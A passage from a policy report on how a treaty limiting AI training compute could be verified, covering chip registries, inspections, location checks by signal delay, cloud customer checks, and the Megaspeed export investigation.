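Avellar and Grunewald suggest testing a registry's accuracy by asking owners to send randomly chosen chips to a nearby US embassy within 24 to 48 hours. An owner who had secretly shipped the chips abroad would struggle to produce them in time. If 100 of a site's 1,000 registered chips were missing, 29 requests would have about a 95 percent chance of picking at least one of them (1 − 0.9^29 ≈ 0.95). Under a treaty, the chips would presumably go to an office of the international body instead.

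In the running case, though, the chips might never have moved. The developer could rent them where the registry lists them and still train a prohibited model.

### Satellite images and electricity use

A government can photograph a data center from orbit without the host's permission. Images of a new building, a substation and rows of cooling units are good evidence that somebody runs a lot of computers there, but they cannot show which computers or what they are used for. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement to stronger methods. Even as a supplement, the images would be weak in the running case, because 1,000 chips fit easily inside an ordinary commercial building.

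Electricity records are more informative. At 1.5 megawatts, each site would use about 830 megawatt-hours over the 23 days. A bill for that amount would support the claim that the chips were working hard, but not that they were training a model. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think a verifier would probably struggle to recognize training from power use alone if a government tried to hide it. They are more hopeful if the verifier can inspect the code for a while, because the verifier would then know how power use varies with each kind of work.

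Timing might help connect the two sites. Chips that train a model together have to stop now and then to exchange results, and a breakdown at one site can hold up the other. If meters in host states A and B recorded dips in power use at the same moments for three weeks, it would be hard to believe this was a coincidence. Ordinary electricity meters take readings too rarely for this. Baker and colleagues propose special sensors, but engineers still have to develop them and the methods for analyzing their readings.

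### Inspections

Inspecting a chip in person shows which country it is in. Inspections require no new technology, and both BIS and Nvidia already check chips at customers' sites.

Inspectors can be fooled, however. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, as Avellar and Grunewald describe it, dummy servers with copied labels and serial numbers replaced real ones that had already left for China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check the credentials of the company's representatives against those it sent in advance, look for signs of tampering and confirm that the machines work. Switching on a sample of the chips and using their keys to verify their identity would be better still.

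Live video inspections cost less, but the site's operator could fake the footage. The inspector can make this harder by asking staff to do something unexpected, such as opening a particular rack.

The timing of visits also matters, because an operator who knows when inspectors are coming can move the evidence first, as Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. If an inspector instead visited each site on one random day in every 30-day period, the chance of a visit during a 23-day run would be between 62 and 77 percent, depending on how the run fell across those periods. An inspector who arrived a day after the run ended might find all 1,000 chips being used to answer customers' questions.

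Inspectors also have to know where to go. The International Atomic Energy Agency's early inspections concentrated on declared facilities and missed Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program. An AI inspectorate that visited only declared data centers could similarly miss a training run at an undeclared one.

### Logs signed by the chips

A chip can use its secret key to sign a statement about its identity and the software it has loaded. This procedure, called attestation, already exists. Nvidia's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example* describes the same procedure for Hopper chips, which include the H100, and the newer Blackwell chips.

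Attestation covers a chip's condition at the time of the request, but a verifier investigating a finished run needs a record of the chip's past activity. Baker and colleagues describe chips that would keep traces of their activity for confidential analysis. A reliable log would tie the run to particular machines better than any other evidence, because it could show which chips executed the program and when. But the technical problems are still unsolved, and each side would have to trust chips that the other side's companies might have designed. Chips that aren't secure enough might need to be replaced.

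Devices outside the chips could instead record the data that passes between chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) develops this idea for a whole cluster's network traffic. The equipment could work with older chips, but it too needs more development before a treaty could depend on it.

A log might also be false. *How a bug of AI hardware may become a feature for AI* describes a possible check. Computers round numbers slightly differently depending on their hardware and settings. In experiments with finished models on dozens of setups, repeating a task on the same setup almost always gave exactly the same results, and the differences between setups were consistent. A verifier could therefore repeat a small part of the logged work on the hardware named in the log and compare the results. This might expose a false claim about the type of chip, but not about where the chip was.

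With good logs, a data center could show that it had too few unexplained hours of chip time left over to carry out a prohibited run. At the running case's speed, reaching 10^24 FLOP takes:

- 10^24 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 3,600) ≈ 694,000 chip-hours

Each site supplied 552,000 chip-hours. Host state A could therefore pass this test even if it could explain none of them. Only a verifier that added up the unexplained hours at both sites, 1,104,000 in all, would find enough for a violation.

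### Measuring distance by signal delay

Avellar and Grunewald also discuss a way to check a chip's location without visiting it. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip an unpredictable number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back, and the landmark measures how long this takes.

Light in optical fiber covers about 200 km per millisecond. In a round trip of 10 milliseconds it can travel at most 2,000 km, so the chip must be within 1,000 km of the landmark. The chip is probably much closer, because cables rarely run straight and equipment along the way delays the signal.

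| Place | Distance from central Singapore | Shortest possible round trip in fiber |
|---|---|---|
| Johor Bahru, Malaysia | 25 km | 0.25 milliseconds |
| Kuala Lumpur, Malaysia | 310 km | 3.1 milliseconds |
| Jakarta, Indonesia | 890 km | 8.9 milliseconds |
| Shenzhen, China | 2,600 km | 26 milliseconds |

A chip that answers a landmark server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds cannot be in Shenzhen. Even with a radio link at nearly the speed of light, 300 km per millisecond, the chip could be no more than 1,500 km away. But it could be in Singapore, Malaysia or Indonesia.

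Telling Singapore from Johor Bahru would require detecting a difference of a quarter of a millisecond, and a detour or a busy network can easily add more than that. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank where Grunewald works, puts the method's accuracy at about 10 to 1,000 km. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports location checks, puts it at about 50 miles (80 km). Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts it at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Singapore and Johor are only about a kilometer apart at the narrowest point, so the method would not be accurate enough by any of these estimates.

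Measurements from several landmarks can narrow down where a chip is, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests adding data about the network for chips close to a border. A landmark inside the data center would also help, but a host that lets the verifier install one could also let an inspector in.

A slow response proves much less about a chip's location than a fast one, because the chip's owner can always delay a response but cannot make the signal travel faster than light. A chip that takes 30 milliseconds to respond might be in Shenzhen, or in Singapore on a busy network. The method is therefore better at showing that a chip was not in a distant state than at showing that it was. If host state A says that a group of chips was never on its territory, quick responses to a landmark on another continent would strongly support that claim.

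These location checks assume that the right chip is responding. Someone who extracted its key could use a different machine to respond from another location. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose recognizing chips by small physical differences instead of stored keys. Their method identified up to 100 percent of chips correctly, but only in small tests. GPS is more precise than delay measurement, but IAPS considers it much easier to fake, and its signals may not reach a chip inside a data center.

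The measurement also applies only to the moment when the landmark makes it. A verifier that starts checking after the run will learn where the chips are now, but it needs signed results from those 23 days to prove where they were during the run.

### Nvidia's location software and the Chip Security Act

Delay measurement is further along than signed activity logs. Engineers have tried a simple version on H100s, and AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites research suggesting that fewer than 500 landmarks would give good accuracy worldwide. Avellar and Grunewald put the cost at under $1 million to develop the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the landmarks. Both amounts are tiny compared with the profits of a large chip company.

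Nvidia introduced its own location software, Fleet Intelligence, in 2025. It uses server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia said the software only reads data from the chip and cannot switch the chip off (Free Malaysia Today, *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*, 2025).

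On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neocloud" providers (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. The software then covered more than 100,000 chips. Nvidia did not say when the requirement would start or which chips it would cover. Voltgrid News relays a report that the signed statements on which the software depends work only on Blackwell chips and the newer Vera Rubin generation. That would exclude the H100s in the running case, even though H100s can already sign such statements for other purposes.

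The tool is also meant for audits by BIS. Other parties to a treaty would need their own access to the results, and China would probably not accept a case based on data from an American company's servers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests using location checks to support an audited chip registry. The registry would be easier to share if an international body ran both it and the checks.

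The US Congress may soon require some kind of location check. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. The committee's version would give the Commerce Department up to a year after the bill became law to require a security mechanism on exported advanced chips. Measuring signal delay is one option, but the department could choose periodic inspections instead. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the US chip makers' lobby, called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia had privately told him it could meet them (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)).

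As of 5 December 2026, the bill is not law. In November, Congress was considering it and two other chip bills for the annual defense act. Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed a group of chip measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that his was the last approval needed to add three chip export bills to the act, presumably the same three. Congress still has to pass the act.

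### Traces of the hardware in a finished model

A verifier who has a copy of the model but no access to the machines may still find evidence of the hardware in the model itself. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, published on 12 November 2026, found traces of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in six models from four Chinese companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group. Exporting these chips to China requires a US license, and nobody has reported one.

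Before training begins, software fills a model with random-looking numbers calculated from a starting number called a seed. A chip splits this job into many threads, which run in parallel. The same seed always gives the same numbers, but the thread count determines where each number goes in the model. *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means* (Owen, 2026) reports that an H100 uses 270,336 threads and that Blackwell chips use either 303,104 or 311,296.

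Training then changes most of the numbers but leaves some almost unchanged, such as those for words that never appeared in the training data. The researchers searched about 6 trillion combinations of seed and layout for the one that best reproduced these almost unchanged numbers, then tested it on parts of the model they had not used in the search. For two of the six models, they also reproduced the pattern on real Blackwell chips.

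Coincidence does not plausibly explain the matches. In a search that large, the best accidental match should be about 8 standard deviations above ordinary random variation, and the best matches for the six models were 49 to 1,385 above it. The method was also right for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. But 24 is a small sample, and a method that was wrong 12 percent of the time would still get all 24 right about once in twenty tries.

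An unusual setup of a chip from AMD, Nvidia's rival, could produce the same layout. The researchers ruled this out for DeepSeek-V4-Flash by checking 377 values for which the two makers' chips give different results. The model matched Nvidia on 363 and AMD on none. The researchers consider AMD very unlikely for the other five models but have not excluded it. The traces also come from the machine that created the starting numbers, and a developer could have trained the model on a different machine.

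Even identifying the chip with certainty would not show where it was. Chinese companies can rent Nvidia chips abroad, and a customer in Shenzhen can log in to a data center in Johor (China Money Network's *China's AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026)). The White House adviser Michael Kratsios has said that Moonshot gained access to advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand. Unemployment Labs says that its findings do not establish where the chips were or whether anyone broke the export rules.

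In the running case the method would be even less helpful, because it cannot distinguish an H100 from an H200 or from the H800, a version Nvidia made for China. Data centers all over the world have these chips. The seed might be more useful. If a verifier recovered an unusual seed from the finished model and found the same one in training code at host state A's data center, that would link the model to the building.

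### Training spread over several sites

Splitting a run between data centers is already normal for some large developers. Google trained its Gemini 2.5 models, released in 2025, on several groups of 8,960 chips in more than one data center. It has not published the total number of operations the training used.

Smaller groups have trained models over the ordinary internet. In 2026, the Covenant project released a model with 72 billion parameters, which independent participants had trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens (pieces of words). The developers described it as the largest run of its kind. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the run used about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly half the draft treaty's limit.

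Training across long distances is somewhat less efficient because chips have to wait for each other's results. Prime Intellect, a US start-up, measured this in late 2024 when it trained a smaller model on up to 112 H100s on three continents. Its chips ran at 43.3 percent of their peak speed without long-distance communication, 41.4 percent when all the sites were in the United States and 36.2 percent when they were spread across the world. The worldwide run was therefore about 16 percent slower than it would have been without long-distance communication. If the developer in the running case lost as much, it would cross the limit on the eighteenth day instead of the fifteenth, which is a small drawback if the split hides the violation.

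A limit that applied to each site separately would therefore be easy to defeat. Take a cluster of 16 H100s, the largest that the draft allows outside declared sites, at the running case's speed:

- One cluster: 16 × 4 × 10^14 = 6.4 × 10^15 operations per second, or about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP
- Sixty clusters: 60 × 6.4 × 10^15 ≈ 3.8 × 10^17 operations per second, or about 30 days

With a 16 percent loss of efficiency, the sixty clusters would need 36 days. Their chips would cost about $30 million, and each cluster would fit in a small room.

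The draft's definition of a cluster, like the US rule on linked data centers, covers chips in different places that work together, so the sixty rooms would count as one undeclared cluster of 960 chips. But someone still has to discover that the rooms are linked, and the inspectors may not know that any of them exist.

This is one reason Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centers. If a registry showed that 960 chips had gone to sixty unfamiliar addresses in a few months, the verifier would know where to look, even though no single address had received enough to attract attention.

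For data centers that inspectors can enter, Scher and Thiergart like the idea of limiting how much data can pass in and out. Chips that answer users' questions send and receive only a little text, while chips that train a model together exchange large updates. A group of 128 chips with a slow outside connection could still run a chatbot but would be of little use in a larger training run. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could probably impose such a limit with small changes to existing technology. But newer training methods need less frequent exchanges, so the limit would have to become stricter over time.

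### What would settle the dispute

In the running case, unannounced inspections of both data centers during the run would come closest to settling where it took place. The inspectors would check that the chips were real and working, then copy the training code, the network records and the latest saved version of the model. If both sites had the same code and saved versions from the same stage of training, and their network records showed regular exchanges of large files, it would be very hard to argue that the sites were running separate projects. Inspectors could do all of this with existing technology.

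If the verifier arrives after the developer has deleted everything, it has to rely on records that somebody else kept. A registry could show which chips should have been at each site, and stored delay measurements could rule out distant countries. The operator's electricity and network records could show when the chips were busy and where their data went. Together these might prove that two groups of chips in two countries worked on the same thing for 23 days, but not that they were training a model, let alone how many operations they performed. Only activity logs or a seized copy of the training code could establish those facts. A treaty should therefore require operators to keep such records for several years and give copies to the international body during the work.

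Host states with chips near a shared border should especially want inspections. If host states A and B were Singapore and Malaysia, delay measurements could not show which half of the chips was in which country, and each government might say that more of the chips were in the other country. An inspector could settle that in an afternoon by counting the chips in each building, though the rental contract might still name an unknown company.

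## What cloud contracts and payments reveal about who the run was for

The company named on a rental contract may never have trained a model. It may resell computing power or have signed on behalf of somebody else. After counting the chips in both data centers, inspectors still have to find out whose run it was, and for that they depend mostly on commercial records.

### From the chip owner to the developer

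In the simplest version of the running case, the developer rents directly from the company that owns the chips. Real arrangements often include intermediaries. For example, the owner might lease its machines to a cloud company, which sells blocks of time to a reseller, which sells them to a small front firm that the developer set up to place the order.

| Company | What it holds | State best placed to demand it | Where the trail can break |
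|---|---|---|---|
| Chip owner | Purchase orders, serial numbers, lease to the cloud company | Owner state | It may know only the cloud company |
| Data center operator | Lease of the space, electricity bills, visitor records | Host state | It deals only with its tenant |
| Cloud company | Contract with the reseller, usage by chip and hour, access logs | State where the cloud company is based, or the host state if the logs are on site | All the activity appears under the reseller's account |
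| Reseller | Customer's name, invoices, payments received | State where the reseller is based | It may keep poor records, lie or close down |
| Front firm | Instructions and money from the developer | State where the firm is registered | It may have no office and no staff |

When a customer rents chips through a reseller, the cloud company has the best record of what happened on the chips, but the reseller has the customer's name. A verifier needs information from both companies, which may be in different countries.

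A government can order companies on its own territory to produce records. Under a 2018 law, the CLOUD Act, US courts can also make cloud companies under US jurisdiction hand over data they control, even if it is stored abroad. Otherwise an investigator usually has to ask the foreign government for help. A US presidential review group estimated in 2013 that foreign requests to the United States took about ten months on average, while the training run in the running case lasts 23 days. The foreign government can also refuse, and China's Data Security Law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official approval. A treaty should therefore require every company in the chain to give these records directly to the international body.

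When a contract is false, payments can sometimes help identify the real customer. In a US smuggling case that The Wire China describes from court documents, a company called Fortune Global wired $1.5 million to another called Hao Global in January 2025. Two days later, a middleman paid the computer maker Lenovo the same amount as a deposit on an order for 2,400 Nvidia chips, and falsely told Lenovo that the user was an AI company in Thailand. An investigator with both bank statements would have had good reason to check whether the chips were for someone else.

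Paperwork alone deserves less trust. In another case, US prosecutors allege that four people used fake contracts and a supposed Tampa real estate company that never dealt in real estate, according to Fox Business' *2 Americans, 2 Chinese nationals accused of illegally exporting Nvidia GPUs*. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors describe a "rotating cast" of brokers between the seller and the buyers (Bloomberg's *US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to Alibaba Via Thailand* (2026)). Both cases involve alleged hardware smuggling. Disguising a rental ought to be easier, since nothing has to cross a border.

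### Know-your-customer checks for compute

Banks have to confirm a customer's identity before opening an account. In 2023, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed a similar duty for companies that rent out very large amounts of computing power. These companies would verify their customers, keep records and report the most advanced training projects to the government. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Egan and colleagues argued that cloud companies could also check what customers told them about their work and cut off customers that broke the rules.

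In January 2024, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and make their foreign resellers do the same. The companies would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. This reporting duty rested on an executive order with a provisional threshold of 10^26 operations, about sixty times as many as in the running case. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the proposal appears to have stalled.

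A narrower check did become law. Since January 2026, an exporter that wants the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to consider licensing chips of roughly the H200's class for export to China or Macau has had to list the intended remote users. The list covers users that are located in, are headquartered in or have their ultimate parent in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela. The exporter must get the names from the recipient or from anyone else in the deal who knows them. The recipient must also screen its customers. A cloud company may not pass on a model trained on the chips to a user not disclosed in the license unless BIS agrees.

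This list is close to what a verifier would want, but it has large gaps. It covers only the customers a company expects, so it can miss others who later log in. It also applies only to exports from the United States to China and Macau, so it would not identify anyone using chips in Malaysia.

The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would extend the export controls to remote use of chips located elsewhere. BIS built its powers around physical goods, and Stanciuc (2026) writes in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that it is unclear whether the agency can police cloud deals without new legislation. The bill had not become law by early December, so BIS's November rule, with its duty to investigate customers, rests on the agency's existing powers and may face a challenge in court. Even if the Act passes, it will give BIS legal authority but will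 not set up a working system of checks.

### What happened when banks tried it

Anti-money-laundering rules have had mixed results over decades of testing. The political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as consultants who wanted to set up companies without revealing who owned them. They emailed about 3,700 firms in 182 countries that set up companies for clients. International standards already called for identity checks, but almost half the firms that replied did not ask for proper identification, and 22 percent asked for none. Firms in well-known tax havens were more careful than those in rich countries such as the United States.

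A verifier could run the same test on resellers of computing power by trying to rent 1,000 chips under a false name. The verifier would learn more from this than from reading the resellers' compliance policies.

Banks also report far more transactions than investigators can follow up. Europol, the EU's police agency, found in 2017 that investigators followed up only about a tenth of the suspicious transaction reports they received. Reports of large compute rentals should be easier to follow up, because far fewer customers rent a thousand AI chips than move suspicious sums of money.

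Some banking rules address almost the same problem that resellers create. When one bank sends money through another, the second bank may know only the first. US rules therefore require banks to pass on the sender's name and account with any transfer of $3,000 or more. A cloud treaty could likewise require each reseller to pass the user's identity up the chain. US law also makes it a crime to split cash deposits to avoid the $10,000 reporting threshold, even if the money was earned legally. Splitting a training run between providers to stay below a limit could similarly be an offense, and the accuser would then not have to prove that the whole run was large enough to be banned.

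### Chinese developers on rented chips

Some of the largest AI developers routinely train models on chips in other countries. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training new models in Southeast Asian data centers to get access to Nvidia chips. In March 2026, w.media's *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidea B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia* relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that ByteDance was working with a regional company, Aolani Cloud, to deploy 36,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips in Malaysia. Aolani was to buy the servers from Aivres, a California company. An accuser in that case would have to consider a Chinese developer, a Southeast Asian cloud company, an American supplier and a building in Malaysia, even before locating the engineers.

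US officials became more worried in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model that scored nearly as high as the latest American ones. The White House accused Moonshot of getting banned chips and of remotely using chips in Thailand. Days later, BIS's enforcement staff began a review, listing countries through which smugglers move chips into China and, separately, countries where Chinese companies use chips remotely. Stanciuc notes that renting chips this way was generally legal at the time.

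So the government with the most power over these chips was still working out where Chinese companies rented them more than a year after the practice became common knowledge in the industry. The Business Times' *China AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity amid spy scandal* (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that by November Chinese companies were trying to reserve more capacity abroad before the rules changed.

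These arrangements may make commercial records look more informative than they would be under a ban. A customer that could rent legally had less reason to hide its name than a developer planning a prohibited run would have.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is the most detailed public example of such a chain. It is under criminal investigation, so it matters which parts of the story come from records and which are still allegations.

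Megaspeed's purchases are fairly well documented. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, puts its imports of Nvidia hardware at $4.6 billion between 2022 and 2025. According to Thairath Online, customs data from Malaysia and Indonesia show about 136,000 chips, more than half of them Blackwells. AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026) cites company filings showing that Megaspeed's assets grew from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, and its revenue from nothing to $294 million.

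The same filings show that another Singapore company, Swiftdata, holds all of Megaspeed's shares, but they reveal little about who ultimately controls either company. The same two Singapore citizens are the only listed officers of both. C4ADS found a web of ultimate owners who "may have ties" to China, which is a reason to investigate further but does not establish that China controls Megaspeed.

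Much more is known about Megaspeed's customers since Reuters reviewed 110 internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025. They total about $13.3 billion, including deposits, loans and overlapping deals. Apex Enterprise Solutions, Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore, is a recurring customer. In March 2025, the records listed refundable deposits from Apex of $2.12 billion for 615 computing modules and $1.52 billion for 440 Blackwell systems, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026).

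Some of the entries seem to cover the same machines. Megaspeed's Malaysian unit, Speedmatrix, ordered 2,248 servers with H200 chips from Aivres, and one of the deals with Apex is for 2,248 computing modules. Speedmatrix also ordered 249 Blackwell modules, and another deal listed with Apex adds 44,820 petaflops of capacity (a petaflop is 10^15 operations per second). That is exactly 180 petaflops per module, the 16-bit speed of a standard Nvidia rack of 72 Blackwell chips. The published entries do not confirm either match, but both look too exact to be coincidence. With the full contracts, an investigator could probably trace particular machines from the American supplier to Alibaba's subsidiary.

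The records do not identify the end users, show whether companies in China connected to the chips, or show that any hardware reached China (AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026)). The Straits Times adds that Reuters could not establish which deals went ahead. Apex might have used the computing power for Alibaba's own models or supplied it to others. At the running case's 40 percent efficiency, 44,820 petaflops could cross the draft treaty's limit in under 16 hours, and a monthly invoice for the whole block would be the same whether or not anyone had done so.

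The records also include about $300 million in cloud agreements between Megaspeed's own units in Singapore and Malaysia. Such deals are common within a group of companies, but each gives an investigator another contract to read and perhaps another government to ask. *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (Cheong and Liang, 2026) reports that Megaspeed had seven subsidiaries in five overseas markets.

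No one has proven that Megaspeed broke the law. The US Department of Justice is leading a criminal investigation into possible export violations, and US authorities say Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025 (Evertiq, *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed*, 2026). The November rule that blacklisted Megaspeed and Apex cites a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diverting chips, but does not state that a diversion occurred (Bot Mutiny, *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce*, 2026). Alibaba denies that Apex ever diverted chips in violation of US rules.

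Megaspeed also denies wrongdoing. It says it cooperated with US inspections and has hired an American law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its chips (CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026)). An honest census could rebut the smuggling allegation by showing that the chips are where they should be, but it would not show who had used them.

The US investigation began in 2024, according to CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Two years later, the public record still does not identify the people who used the computers. Investigators may know more than they have published, but a verifier who needed two years to identify them could not stop a run or do much about the copies of the model.

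### Whether a provider can recognize a prohibited run

Cloud companies don't want to read their customers' files, and customers who encrypt their work may make it impossible. The provider does know how many chips each customer used and for how long. This sets a ceiling on what the customer can have computed. An H100 can perform at most about 1.98 × 10^15 operations per second at 8-bit precision, so the least chip time that could reach the ban's limit is:

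- 10^24 ÷ (1.98 × 10^15 × 3,600) ≈ 140,000 chip-hours

Reaching the limit on H100s takes about 140,000 chip-hours, which costs about $280,000 at $2 per chip-hour. A customer who spent less than this on H100s cannot have crossed the limit with them, so the provider can clear that customer from the bill alone. The developer in the running case used 552,000 chip-hours at each site, so both halves of the run would need further checks.

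Investigators can next check workload patterns. Chips that train one model exchange large updates and tend to work in step at a steady rate day and night, while chips that run a chatbot get busier when users are awake. A provider can see much of this from electricity use and the volume of network traffic, so if a cloud company hosted training on 1,000 chips for three weeks, its claim that it had no idea is not very believable.

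The patterns are less clear than they used to be. A developer may have a model write text in bulk all night to produce training data, which removes the daily rhythm. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the graded results, so the chips spend much of their time producing answers, just as they would for users. Weather simulations, like training, keep many chips working in step. Some customers rent whole machines and install their own software, so the provider can see little more than electricity and network readings. A customer who wanted to hide a training run could add fake traffic or irregular pauses, though this would slow the work somewhat.

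Even with better sensors, a lawful run of 9 × 10^23 FLOP on the developer's 2,000 chips would look exactly like the prohibited one for the first 13 days. The provider in host state A also sees only half of the run, as does the government there.

It seems that a provider can usually notice a large training run but often cannot tell whether it is prohibited. This would matter less under an approval system, because the provider would ask every customer above the ceiling for the international body's written approval, check that the dates and number of chips matched, and report any customer who had no approval or exceeded the approved amount. The international body would still need each user's real name to add up their total across providers, because two accounts held by two front firms would look like two small users.

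Billing records are hard for one party to falsify because the customer, the bank and perhaps a tax office have matching figures, but they show only how much someone bought. Workload patterns give an idea of what the chips were doing, but a single company holds the data and may delete them within weeks, and the customer can distort the patterns.

### Finding the real user

In the running case, the verifier would start with the cloud company's usage records for the 2,000 chips. These lead to the reseller's account, and the reseller's invoices lead to the front firm. The front firm's bank statement might be the decisive document. If it showed that the developer had paid the front firm about $2.2 million in installments that matched the reseller's invoices, the developer would have trouble explaining what else the payments were for.

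The developer could say that the front firm resold the computing power to an unrelated customer. Access logs would help to test this claim because they record which accounts and network addresses connected to the machines. Engineers who also worked on the developer's own systems may have used the same addresses or login keys for both. But a careful engineer can hide an address by connecting through a third country, so finding no match would not rule out the developer's involvement.

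The transfer of the finished model is harder to explain away. Developers often train on about 20 tokens for each parameter. At that ratio, a run of 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP would produce a model with about 115 billion parameters, which would fill a file of roughly 230 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Someone has to copy that file out of the data center to make much use of it elsewhere. If network records show a transfer of that size to the developer's storage on the last day of the run, and inspectors find the same file there, that is strong evidence that the run was for the developer, however many companies signed contracts in between.

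After a credible warning, the treaty should require every company in the chain, including landlords, to preserve its records so that the verifier can still get them. Tom's Hardware reports that a data center company owned by the investment firm Bain Capital removed Megaspeed as a tenant. That is understandable, but a tenant that leaves with its servers also takes the logs stored on them. Whether a provider reported a customer or stayed silent is another clue to who the run was for.

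Some resellers will say they don't know who their customer was. A treaty could hold a company responsible as the user if it cannot identify its customer, and could allow cloud companies to sell large blocks of computing time only to resellers with a license and enough assets to pay a fine. Resellers would then have a financial reason to find out who their customers are. But the developer's directors could still say that the front firm's manager, who is their employee, ordered the run without telling them.

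## What ownership records and staff reveal about who gave the orders

Even if the front firm's manager in the running case ordered the run alone, somebody at the developer approved about $2.2 million in payments to that firm. The developer's accounts should show who approved them, and that person's emails may show the reason.

The verifier also has to find out whether someone above the company made the decision. An owner, a lender or a government may have wanted the model and might not appear in the company's own records.

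### Four kinds of control

Four different people or governments might each hold a different kind of power over one company. Legal ownership means holding the shares. Voting control means being able to win a shareholder vote or choose the directors. A company is financially dependent on whoever could ruin it by withdrawing money or supplies. Day-to-day direction means telling the staff what to do.

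Company registers are the usual evidence of legal ownership, but a shareholder's votes aren't always proportional to their stake. Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13 percent of Meta but has about 61 percent of the votes because his shares carry extra votes. Contracts can also give control without shares. In many Chinese internet groups, Chinese citizens own an operating company on paper, while private contracts give its profits and major decisions to a parent in the Cayman Islands. A verifier who read only the Chinese register would misidentify who controls the company.

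To establish who controls the votes, the verifier needs the company's articles of association and any shareholder agreement, which often lists decisions that need a particular investor's consent. These documents matter most when a government holds a special share. In 2021, a Chinese state-backed company bought 1 percent of an important ByteDance subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. The US government took almost 10 percent of Intel in 2025 but gained less influence inside the company, because it agreed to have no board seat and to vote with the board on most matters.

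A special share is weak evidence that a government ordered anything, because many such shares only let the holder block decisions. But if a state-appointed director received papers describing a prohibited run, the government will find it hard to deny knowing about the run.

Loan terms can reveal financial dependence. Suppose a state bank lends the developer $50 million on condition that the bank approves any new contract above $1 million. The bank's file on the $2.2 million rental would then show what the developer told the bank. The developer could avoid the condition by splitting the rental into three smaller contracts, though three contracts for the same chips would look odd.

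A large company's board might never discuss a $2.2 million expense, so internal purchase approvals and messages between managers are more likely than board minutes to show who decided. Baker and colleagues treat financial audits as a supplement to stronger methods because a company can forge its documents. They add that forgery is harder if employees can report it.

### How open the registers were in 2025 and 2026

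An investigator who wants to know who owns an AI company will often have to search in several of these places:

| Place | What anyone could look up | Who could see the real owners |
|---|---|---|
| China | Registered shareholders and the company's legal representative | Government agencies, and banks carrying out checks |
| Singapore | Directors and registered shareholders, for a small fee | Government agencies |
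| Cayman Islands | Current directors, for a fee | Government agencies and, since early 2025, applicants such as journalists with a "legitimate interest" |
| United States | Little about the owners of private companies | No general register, because the Treasury exempted US-registered companies from reporting in March 2025 |
| European Union | Varies by country | Government agencies, and applicants with a legitimate interest under rules due by July 2026 |
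| United Kingdom | Directors, shareholders and people with significant control, free of charge | Anyone |

Of these countries, the United Kingdom had the most open ownership register, and the United States, where many of the largest developers are based, had weakened its own. Most registers record people who hold more than about 25 percent of a company's shares or votes, or who control it in some other way. If four investors hold exactly a quarter each, none may appear. Companies usually supply the information themselves, so a front man's name can stay in the register for years.

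A treaty could give the international body direct access to the closed registers. The body would also need the power to demand shareholder agreements and loan contracts, which almost no register contains.

### Manus, a company that changed countries

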